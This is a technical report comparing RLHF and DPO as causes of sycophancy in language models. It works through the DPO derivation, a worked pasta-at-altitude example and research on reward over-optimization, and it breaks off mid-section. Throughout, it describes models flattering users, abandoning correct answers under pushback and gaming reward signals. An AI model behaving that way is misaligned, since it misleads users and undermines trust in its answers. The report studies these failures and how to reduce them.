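# Whether Removing the Reward Model Reduces Proxy Bias and Sycophancy in Language Models

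## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two methods of adjusting a language model to people's preferences. Developers use them late in training, when the model already writes fluently but does not reliably give the answers people want. Both methods start from pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. RLHF first trains a reward model to predict those judgments, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

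Chatbots that have gone through such training are often sycophantic: they agree with users or flatter them when they should correct them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users reported that it praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions. Some researchers attribute sycophancy to the reward model. If they are right, a method without a separate reward model should reduce it, which is the claim this report examines. Judging the claim requires some technical terms, because the answer depends largely on which step of the process introduces the error.

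### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a user camping at 3,000 metres writes that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain, so the pasta will need less time. This is false because air pressure falls with altitude, so water at that height boils at about 90 °C and pasta takes longer to cook. One possible answer agrees, compliments the user's grasp of physics and suggests taking two minutes off. Another explains that water boils at a lower temperature there and suggests adding a few minutes.

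A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which one a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Researchers call the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose a user states a mistaken belief about physics, and one response corrects it while the other agrees. A judge who knows the physics will probably choose the correction, but a judge who shares the user's belief or likes the warmer tone may choose the response that agrees. The label doesn't record the reason for the choice.

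Before using any pairs, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. For the pasta question, an SFT example would be one sound answer, with no second answer to compare it to. Preference training starts from the resulting model. Developers also keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, to measure later changes against. The model they continue to train is the policy, a term for a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. At first, the policy might agree with the pasta user 40 percent of the time and correct them 60 percent of the time, and preference training shifts those proportions.

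The reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding a final layer that outputs a score. They fit it to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the agreeing answer scores 1.5 and the correction 0.5, the reward model predicts that judges will prefer agreement about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as the network allows.

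Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Unchecked, this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text towards whatever happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drift. The policy then maximizes

average r − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

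where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A larger β means less drift. If the agreeing answer outscores the correction, PPO moves probability towards agreement, and β limits how far it goes.

DPO does the work of the reward model and of PPO in one step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the penalized objective has an exact solution, and they used it to rewrite the reward model's loss as a loss on the policy. For one pair the loss is

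−log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

where π is the policy's probability for a response and π_ref the reference model's. The loss falls as the policy raises the chosen response, relative to the reference model, above the rejected one. Each β-weighted log-ratio stands where a reward model's score stood in the Bradley–Terry formula, and for that reason researchers call it the implicit reward. If the judge chose the correction, DPO widens the gap in favour of correcting the pasta user; if the judge chose the agreeing answer, it widens the gap the other way. In its basic form the method uses only the responses already in the dataset, and the policy writes nothing new during training.

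RLHF sometimes refers to every method that learns from preferences, including DPO. Comparing the two makes sense only if RLHF refers more narrowly to methods that use an explicit reward model.

### What counts as sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a formal study of the problem, describes sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied belief even when doing so conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. Agreeing with a user who says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so pasta takes longer to cook, is therefore not sycophantic, because the user is right. A test that only counts how often a model agrees would penalize correct answers like this one and give a perfect score to a model that contradicted everyone. Researchers need to establish whether the user is right before they count agreement as sycophancy.

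The behaviour takes several forms:

- Agreement with a stated opinion or belief, as in the pasta example. On questions with no settled answer, the telltale sign is that the model's view changes with the view the user has declared.
- Giving up a correct answer because the user objects. The model first explains that the pasta takes longer, the user replies "are you sure?" without offering any argument, and the model reverses itself. A reversal in response to good evidence is a different thing and a welcome one.
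- Unwarranted praise. A model calls a mediocre poem superb once the user mentions having written it.
- Social validation. A user describes treating a friend badly and asks whether that was reasonable, and the model offers reassurance. There may be no fact to look up here, only a judgment that a sensible adviser would have made differently.

These forms of sycophancy can vary independently. A model can stick to the correct boiling point when a user disagrees and still overpraise the user's poem, so measuring one form reveals little about the others. Some sycophancy is also hard to detect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that build arguments to fit the user's belief and omit the counterevidence, without explicitly agreeing. The camper, for example, might get a list of tips for cooking pasta quickly at altitude, which a test that searches for "you're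 right" would miss.

### The argument for dropping the reward model

At its strongest, the case for DPO runs as follows.

1. A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment. It learns from a limited set of pairs, and it has to reduce everything that the judges cared about to one number. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the pairs themselves capture human preferences incompletely.
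2. RLHF optimizes the policy against the copy. While PPO runs, no judge reads the new responses, and the score is the only guide. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the result, and then introduces DPO as the alternative.
3. Errors in the copy compound. PPO favours high scores wherever they occur, including places where the score is wrong. As the policy changes, its responses also come to look less like the ones on which the reward model trained. The score can go on rising while real quality stalls or falls, a pattern that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, call reward over-optimization. A reward model that overrates agreement slightly could in this way produce a policy that agrees far too much.
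4. DPO trains on the pairs directly and skips the copy. The judges' choices reach the policy without passing through a second network, and there is no separate score for the policy to exploit.

It would follow that, given the same pairs, DPO yields the less sycophantic model.

No single source makes the whole argument. The most careful version of its technical half comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They argue that RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that a score for each response can stand in for comparisons between responses. The second is that a reward model can generalize from the collected data to the new responses that the policy samples. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first. The paper draws no conclusion about flattery. *BiasDPO* (2024), which applies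 DPO to reducing bias in language models, goes further and states that doing without a separate reward model can make the method "less prone to reward hacking", which means raising the reward without improving what it stands for.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* reports that sycophancy becomes more pronounced during RLHF and that the learned reward model often rewards it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. Even combined with the statement in *BiasDPO* that DPO is less prone to reward hacking, these claims do not establish that DPO is less prone to sycophancy, because "reward hacking" can mean two things. It can mean exploiting a reward model's mistakes, which the judges would reject if they saw them, or it can mean giving judges the agreement they actually preferred. Removing the reward model addresses its mistakes but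 does not change the judges' preference for agreement.

Rafailov and colleagues claimed much less when they introduced DPO, describing it as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight". They tested it on steering the sentiment of film reviews, summarizing forum posts, and answering single questions in dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summarization, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's output to human-written reference summaries about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. These tests measured general quality and did not distinguish helping a mistaken user from agreeing with one. In the paper's introduction, they note that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it half the time, but this is a reason to train on preferences at all, and it applies equally to RLHF.

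The same paper lists two open questions: how over-optimization appears in DPO, and how well a DPO policy handles unfamiliar inputs compared with learning from an explicit reward function. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument assume answers to both. Two years later, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, still introduced the method by citing its computational efficiency and training stability. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, disputes the idea that DPO skips a copy. In his account, DPO "is learning a reward model at its core", and that model is inside the policy.

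### Four errors that "proxy bias" runs together

Proxy bias is a systematic difference between what a training signal rewards and what its designers want. In the pasta example, the designers want the correction, but the signal favours agreement. Such a difference can arise in four ways, and the argument for DPO applies differently to each.

The preferences themselves may be biased. Perhaps the judges preferred the answer that agreed with the user because they shared the user's error or liked the tone. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic response to a truthful one. A flawless reward model would reproduce that bias, and so would DPO, which trains on the same labels, so removing the reward model cannot correct it. Removal might even pass on more of the bias if the reward model had learned it imperfectly.

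A reward model can also make errors in fitting the preferences. If the judges favoured polite answers, and polite answers in the dataset also tended to agree with the user, the model may learn to reward agreement. Length is a familiar example of such a false cue. *AutoRule* (2025) cites earlier findings that reward models may overfit to superficial features such as the length of a response. DPO removes the reward model's fitting error, but its policy must still be fitted to a limited set of pairs and can learn the same false cue. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares the two methods in a simplified mathematical setting, with finite sets of prompts and responses. In its bounds, RLHF's performance depends on the dimension of the reward function, and DPO's on the dimension of the policy. Removing the reward model therefore moves the fitting problem to the policy,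 where it may be smaller or larger. Not every imperfection in a reward model is harmful. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that a reward model which underfits very one-sided preferences helps to keep the policy close to the reference model, and that DPO loses this restraint.

A fitting error in the reward model is distinct from the policy's exploitation of that error. A reward model can be nearly right on average across the pairs and still do damage, because PPO raises the probability of the responses that the reward model overrates. In another result that *AutoRule* cites, PPO with response length as its only reward performed comparably to PPO with a learned reward model, which shows how strongly a single feature can affect a policy's performance. The argument for DPO is strongest here, because basic DPO has no loop in which the policy writes a response, collects a score and adjusts,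 so the policy cannot exploit a separate scorer. If the judges mostly chose corrections but the reward model still overrated agreement, DPO could well produce the less sycophantic chatbot. However, a DPO policy can still push its own implicit reward too far on the pairs that it has.

Training may also fail on responses unlike the training pairs. For example, every pair might resemble the pasta question, with a single mistaken remark about everyday science, while a user of the finished chatbot insists over five messages on a wrong reading of a tax rule. If such a conversation came up during PPO, the reward model's score for it would be unreliable. DPO removes the need for that score, but the policy must still answer the user, and none of its training pairs show how.

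## What DPO removes from training and what it keeps

DPO removes the separate reward model and the PPO stage, in which the policy generates new responses and is trained on their scores. It keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry assumption, the reference model and β. Under ideal conditions, the policy that minimizes DPO's loss also maximizes RLHF's objective, so a preference for flattery in the pairs has the same effect under either method. Any advantage DPO has on sycophancy must therefore come from the ways real training departs from those conditions.

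### From RLHF's objective to DPO's loss

Write x for the prompt, y for the response and π(y|x) for the probability that the policy answers x with y. The penalized objective that RLHF maximizes is then

E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E_{y∼π} stands for the average over responses that the policy writes. The KL divergence is also an average over those responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so the two terms combine into one:

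E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on these methods, works through the algebra that follows line by line. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · e^{r(x,y)/β} ) ) ]

The denominator is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to 1 across all responses, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum makes them so. That sum is the normalizer, or partition function:

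Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^{r(x,y)/β}

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted reference distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy, written π*, is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^{r(x,y)/β} / Z(x)

Nobody can compute this directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. PPO approaches the same policy by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

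r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

For two responses to one prompt, both scores in the Bradley–Terry formula contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is a preference probability in terms of policies alone:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in place of π*, where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and looks for the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable. The result is the DPO loss. With r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, it shortens to

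−log σ( r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r) )

The gradient of this loss, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest, is

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c) ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_c|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_r|x) ]

Training moves against the gradient, so the expression in square brackets makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor σ(…) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, and near 0 when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

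In theory, replacing r with r̂ loses nothing. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so only differences between scores matter. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that preference data therefore cannot determine a unique reward function until someone fixes the score of one response. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, for any Bradley–Terry reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward has the same score differences. DPO can therefore represent every ranking that a reward model could learn, including one that ranks flattery highest.

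### A 60 percent preference for agreement

Return to the camper who believes that pasta cooks faster on a mountain, and treat all agreeing answers as one response and all corrections as another. Suppose that judges prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the difference in reward between agreement and correction is then

ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

Suppose also that the reference model agrees with the camper 30 percent of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. According to the formula for π*, RLHF multiplies these odds by e^{0.405/β}. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 58, which raises the odds to about 25, so the trained policy agrees about 96 percent of the time. With β = 1, the factor is only 1.5, and agreement rises to about 39 percent.

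DPO's gradient gives the same result. Suppose this pair has 100 labels, 60 with agreement as the chosen response and 40 with the correction. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every label has weight 0.5. The push towards agreement is 60 × 0.5 = 30 and the push towards correction is 40 × 0.5 = 20, so agreement becomes more probable. As the gap in implicit reward widens, the labels for agreement lose weight and the labels for correction gain it. At a gap of 0.405, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, both pushes equal 24, and the policy stops changing. The odds of agreeing have then changed by a factor of e^{0.405/β}, which again gives a 96 percent probability of agreement at β = 0.1 and 39 percent at β = 1.

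Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the general formula. If a share α of judges prefers one response to another, perfect training under either method multiplies the reference model's odds between the two by (α/(1 − α))^{1/β}. Applied to the camper, with the reference model still agreeing 30 percent of the time, it gives these rates:

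| Judges who prefer agreement | Policy agrees, β = 1 | Policy agrees, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 96% |

A small β turns a slight majority among the judges into near-uniform behaviour. Replacing ideal RLHF with ideal DPO changes no number in the table, but raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts agreement in the last row from 96 to 39 percent. A comparison of the two methods that lets β differ may therefore measure the effect of β rather than of the method. The table also shows that preference training does not inherently produce sycophancy, since both methods reduce agreement when most judges prefer the correction.

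The share α does not show who disagreed or why. Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a judge who perceives each response's reward plus random noise, so the 40 percent who chose the correction would have done so because of that noise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead attribute the randomness to which person is asked. Perhaps 40 percent of people know that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude and would choose the correction every time. Neither method can distinguish these cases, and at β = 0.1 both nearly eliminate the answer that the informed minority wanted.

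### Preferences that no set of scores can reproduce

With only two responses, a difference in scores can reproduce any preference share strictly between 0 and 100 percent. With three, scores may be unable to reproduce all the preference shares at once. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) add the log-odds of preferring the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If each response has a single score, the sum must be zero. The average square of this sum, which they call triangle-curl, measures how far the preferences are from any Bradley–Terry model.

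Circular preferences violate the condition, and preferences that form a consistent ranking can violate it too. Suppose that judges prefer warm agreement to cautious agreement 60 percent of the time, and cautious agreement to a correction 60 percent of the time. Scores that fit both figures would predict that the judges prefer warm agreement to the correction 69 percent of the time. If the real figure is 60 percent, no scores fit all three comparisons. When the three kinds of pair are equally common, the best-fitting scores predict 63 percent for warm agreement over the correction, which overstates the judges' preference for flattery. With other patterns of preference, the best-fitting scores would understate it.

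Wills and colleagues show that a larger network does not reduce the part of the error that comes from a failed Bradley–Terry assumption. This error is also no reason to choose one method over the other, because reward-model training and DPO minimize the same loss under a change of variables. With enough data and capacity, they reach the same imperfect fit, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that the two optima also match beyond the Bradley–Terry case. A failed Bradley–Terry assumption can raise or lower sycophancy, but it does so equally under both methods.

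### One label per pair

The 96 percent figure assumes that training uses the true 60–40 split, which preference datasets rarely contain. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the vast majority of these datasets either used a single rater or released only an aggregated verdict. With one label per comparison, the recorded preference for the chosen response is 100 percent, however a larger panel would have voted.

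Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that DPO's drift penalty has no effect on the optimum when every label for a pair favors the same response. The log-odds of a 100 percent preference are infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the policy makes the rejected response less probable, and it reaches its lower limit only when that probability is zero. This holds for any positive β, because multiplying an infinite gap by β leaves it infinite. Collecting several labels per pair may not prevent this. If the true preference for agreeing with the user over correcting them is 60 percent, three independent judges will all choose agreement about 22 percent of the time and all choose the correction about 6 percent of the time.

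Training on single labels can make DPO more or less sycophantic, depending on β. Suppose there are many prompts like the camper's, each with one label, and a policy memorizes every label. It would always agree on the 60 percent of prompts where the label favours agreement and never on the rest, for an average of 60 percent. With true preference shares, the average would have been 96 percent at β = 0.1 and 39 percent at β = 1, so memorizing single labels lowers sycophancy at β = 0.1 and raises it at β = 1. A real network falls between memorization and the result with true shares because it treats similar prompts alike. If it cannot distinguish the prompts at all, their labels pool into a 60–40 split and the finite optimum returns.

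A reward model trained on the same labels has the same infinite optimum, so RLHF has no purely mathematical advantage here. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that, in practice, developers regularize reward models, which keeps the scores finite. Suppose the reward model stops at a gap of 2 in favour of agreement. With β = 1, the resulting policy agrees with the camper 76 percent of the time, whereas DPO trained to its limit would always agree. With β = 0.1, the same gap raises agreement to almost 100 percent, so an underfitted reward model restrains the policy only if its score gaps are small relative to β. Early stopping can also restrain DPO by ending training before the policy reaches the extreme.

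As a remedy, the same paper introduces identity preference optimization (IPO), which also trains on pairs without a reward model. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error,

( log[π_θ(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − log[π_θ(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] − 1/(2β) )²

so that each pair has a finite target. *Margin Adaptive DPO*, a later method paper, describes the effect as a single uniform margin: *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO strengthens the training signal where the true reward gap is small and weakens it where the gap is large. With one label for agreement, IPO would bring the camper's policy to 41 percent agreement at β = 1, where DPO has no finite optimum. With the full 60–40 split it would reach 32 percent at β = 1 and 54 percent at β = 0.1, well below DPO's 39 and 96 percent.

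Those lower figures come from a different objective. IPO maximizes the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response, while DPO in effect maximizes the log-odds, so the same β lets the policy move by different amounts under the two losses. IPO also moves the policy less when the labels favour correction. If 60 percent of judges preferred the correction, DPO at β = 0.1 would cut agreement to below 1 percent and IPO only to about 14 percent. Under IPO, the labels still determine whether agreement rises or falls.

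### Does the equality depend on the reference model?

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, presented a proof that the two methods share an objective only under a further condition. The RLHF-optimal policy must give each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which requires, for every pair,

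log[ π_ref(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] > −( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) / β

If the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly, the drift penalty outweighs the reward, and even the best RLHF policy still favours it. Yang and colleagues argue that in this case RLHF and DPO optimize fundamentally different objectives.

The camper's case can be used to test the theorem. The majority prefers agreement, and the left-hand side is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. With β = 0.1, the right-hand side is −4.05 and the condition holds. With β = 1, it is −0.405 and the condition fails, so the theorem implies that the two methods should have different optima. Yet both optimal policies give agreement the same probability, 39 percent. The RLHF policy favours the answer that most judges rejected, as Yang and colleagues predict, but the DPO policy does too.

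Their proof reaches a different result because it counts only the labels that favour the preferred response. To show that the RLHF policy does not minimize DPO's loss, it raises that response's relative probability a little further and finds that the loss falls. In the camper's case at β = 1, widening the implicit-reward gap from 0.405 to 0.905 lowers the loss on those labels from 0.51 to 0.34. But when the 40 percent of labels that favour the other response are included, the average loss rises from 0.673 to 0.702. The step therefore works only if each pair has one hard label. A clarification in the paper's appendix makes the same assumption when it places DPO's optimum at infinity.

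Under that assumption, however, the proposed condition does not separate the cases either. With one hard label, DPO's loss has no finite minimum whether the reference model is good or bad, so the equality fails even where the condition holds. The equality does hold with true preference probabilities, even where the condition is violated. The half of the proof that argues for equivalence relies on those probabilities, and a later derivation in the same appendix gives DPO the same optimal log-ratio as RLHF without using the condition. The paper identifies a real failure, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already traced it to deterministic labels.

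The experiments still show that the reference model matters. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of the pairs in one dataset violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. They then made worse reference models by fine-tuning on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data. Starting from these models, DPO won only 15 to 17 percent of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), won 24 to 28 percent. None of these runs used RLHF, so they show that a poor reference model hurts DPO but not whether it hurts RLHF less. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the closed-form optimum π* is the reference model's distribution reweighted by a reward factor.

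The policies that CPO is designed to avoid retain some of the reference model's behaviour, so they can be less sycophantic when the reference model is less sycophantic than the judges. In the camper's case, where the judges favour agreement and the reference model tends to correct, such a policy agrees 39 percent of the time, whereas CPO's guarantee would require it to agree more often than it corrects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stricter adherence to the preference data may amplify the data's biases. If the judges instead favour correction and the reference model flatters, retaining the reference model's behaviour preserves sycophancy.

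Actual models stay closer to their starting points than either ideal optimum implies. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, adjusting for length. Zephyr-7B-DPO did so for 54 percent of pairs in a validation set, where perfect training would typically have reached 98 percent. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, reached 53 percent against an ideal of 97 percent. In their DPO experiments, training rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked in the wrong order. Given these results, the equality of the two ideal optima is weak evidence about two finished chatbots. However, the figures cover pairs of specific texts, and a model can become more agreeable in general without reversing its ranking of many pairs.

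### When one network is too limited

The derivation also assumes that the networks can represent whatever the data require. DPO's policy must do this alone, without the separate reward model that shares the task in RLHF. Wills and colleagues cite Gopalan and colleagues, who show that restrictions on the policy can prevent DPO's implicit reward from matching the reward behind the preferences, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

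A network with limited capacity can fail to distinguish users who are right from users who are mistaken. Suppose the two groups are equally common, and judges prefer agreement 90 percent of the time when the user is right and 30 percent when the user is mistaken. The reference model agrees with everyone 30 percent of the time, and β is 1. If every network has enough capacity to distinguish the two groups, DPO and RLHF both produce a policy that agrees with mistaken users about 16 percent of the time.

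If the policy can tell the users apart but the reward model cannot, the reward model learns the overall 60 percent preference and rewards agreement with all of them. RLHF then produces a policy that agrees with mistaken users 39 percent of the time, while the DPO policy remains at 16 percent. This is the case in which removing the reward model reduces sycophancy, as its advocates hope.

If only the policy fails to distinguish users who are right from users who are mistaken, DPO learns the overall preference and agrees 39 percent of the time. RLHF does worse, agreeing with everyone 46 percent of the time. Its reward model correctly gives agreement an advantage of 2.20 with users who are right and a disadvantage of 0.85 with users who are mistaken, but the policy can respond only to the average, 0.675. If the shares of judges who prefer agreement both fall by 20 points, to 70 and 10 percent,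 RLHF does better, agreeing 18 percent of the time compared with 22 percent for DPO. The order changes because DPO averages the judges' choices while RLHF averages the scores, which gives a lopsided majority on one kind of prompt more weight under RLHF.

Limited capacity can therefore favour either method. The camper's chatbot would benefit from DPO if its reward model were weaker than its policy, which is plausible when developers use a small reward model to train a large policy. The benefit is less likely when they build both from the same SFT model.

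### Responses missing from the pairs

PPO computes the drift penalty on responses the policy has just generated, including kinds that no judge has seen. Basic DPO computes its log-ratios only for responses in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO therefore controls the ratio of the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not either probability itself. According to the paper, the pairs almost always impose too few constraints, so many policies minimize the loss equally well.

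A third possible answer to the camper's question is empty praise, which compliments the question but never addresses the boiling point. The reference model agrees 27 percent of the time, corrects 63 percent and gives empty praise 10 percent, and the pairs compare only agreement with correction. With β = 1 and a 60 percent preference for agreement, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy agrees 0.64 times as often as it corrects. A policy that agrees 39 percent of the time, corrects 61 percent and never gives empty praise meets this condition, as does one that agrees 4 percent of the time, corrects 6 percent and gives empty praise 90 percent.

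RLHF has a single optimum here because the reward model gives empty praise a score and the penalty limits how far its probability can move. DPO's solutions include the resulting policy, whatever that score is, as well as others. RLHF's single optimum can still be bad if the score is wrong. If the reward model scores empty praise the same as the correction, the RLHF policy gives empty praise about 9 percent of the time. If the reward model overrates it by 3 points, that rises to 66 percent. The dataset would not reveal this error because none of its comparisons included empty praise.

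The solution DPO reaches depends on where training starts and how changing the probability of one response affects similar ones. The policy starts from the reference model and will not normally jump to 90 percent empty praise, but some probability moves to responses outside the pairs. Lambert explains that the loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one declines faster, and he shows this happening in a training run of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. The probability that both responses lose goes to others. For the camper, it might go to clearer corrections or to more elaborate flattery, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Incomplete coverage could therefore increase or reduce sycophancy under DPO, while its effect under RLHF depends on errors in the scores for unfamiliar responses.

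Better coverage narrows the set of solutions. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a unique optimum if the pairs come from a distribution that includes every response the reference model can produce. Yang and colleagues state a related requirement, that chains of comparisons must link all the responses to each prompt before equal ratios on the pairs imply equal policies. No dataset links all the paragraphs a chatbot could write. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses from the reference model before judges label them. They suggest that developers who reuse someone else's pairs, and don't have the model that wrote them, first train a reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. Either step brings the pairs closer to what the policy writes at the start of training, but as the policy moves away from the reference model, it can still come to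 favour responses that the reference model rarely wrote and that no judge compared.

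## Proxy errors that remain without a separate reward model

Removing the reward model does not prevent over-optimization. In experiments with DPO and two related losses, answers improved early in training and then got worse, much as they do when PPO exploits a reward model. The causes are partly different because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can exaggerate a bias in the preference labels and move probability to responses that aren't in the training pairs.

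### Over-optimization of a reward model

Researchers first measured the exploitation of proxy errors in systems with a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized policies against the smaller models using PPO and best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They then checked the results with the gold model.

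The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues related the gold score to the distance d from the starting policy, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted two curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a reflects the initial gain from optimization, and b reflects how quickly the small model's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With larger reward models, the gold score declined later and more gradually, and more training data also helped. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

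Random error in a score does not necessarily make selection by that score lower quality. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing the highest scores then raises true quality, on average, by half as much as it raises the score. Quality falls only if the noise is of a different kind or the errors are systematic, as when a reward model overrates agreement.

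Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, a policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most

s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where s is the standard deviation of true quality across responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit grows slowly with data. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 10,000 comparisons to 1 million raises it by only about 21 percent. It applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, with or without a reward model in between, so dropping the reward model cannot raise it. The derivation assumes that the quality of one response reveals nothing about the quality of another, which is unrealistic for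 language. Even so, a formula of this form closely fitted experiments in which reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Those experiments did not include DPO.

### The same decline under DPO

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether over-optimization also occurs without a reward model. They compared DPO with IPO, which sets a finite target for the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, and with sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), whose loss is zero once that gap reaches a fixed margin. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For each loss, they tried seven values of β at each model size.

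Because they had no gold model, the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written summaries in the dataset, and the researchers randomized the order of the summaries. They used the share of comparisons that the policy won as their measure of true quality.

With all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell as it moved further. When β was small, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, while the KL divergence kept growing. Training made only one pass through the data, so memorizing repeated examples is unlikely to explain the decline. Gao and colleagues' PPO curve, with the win rate in place of the gold score, fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well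 as their curve.

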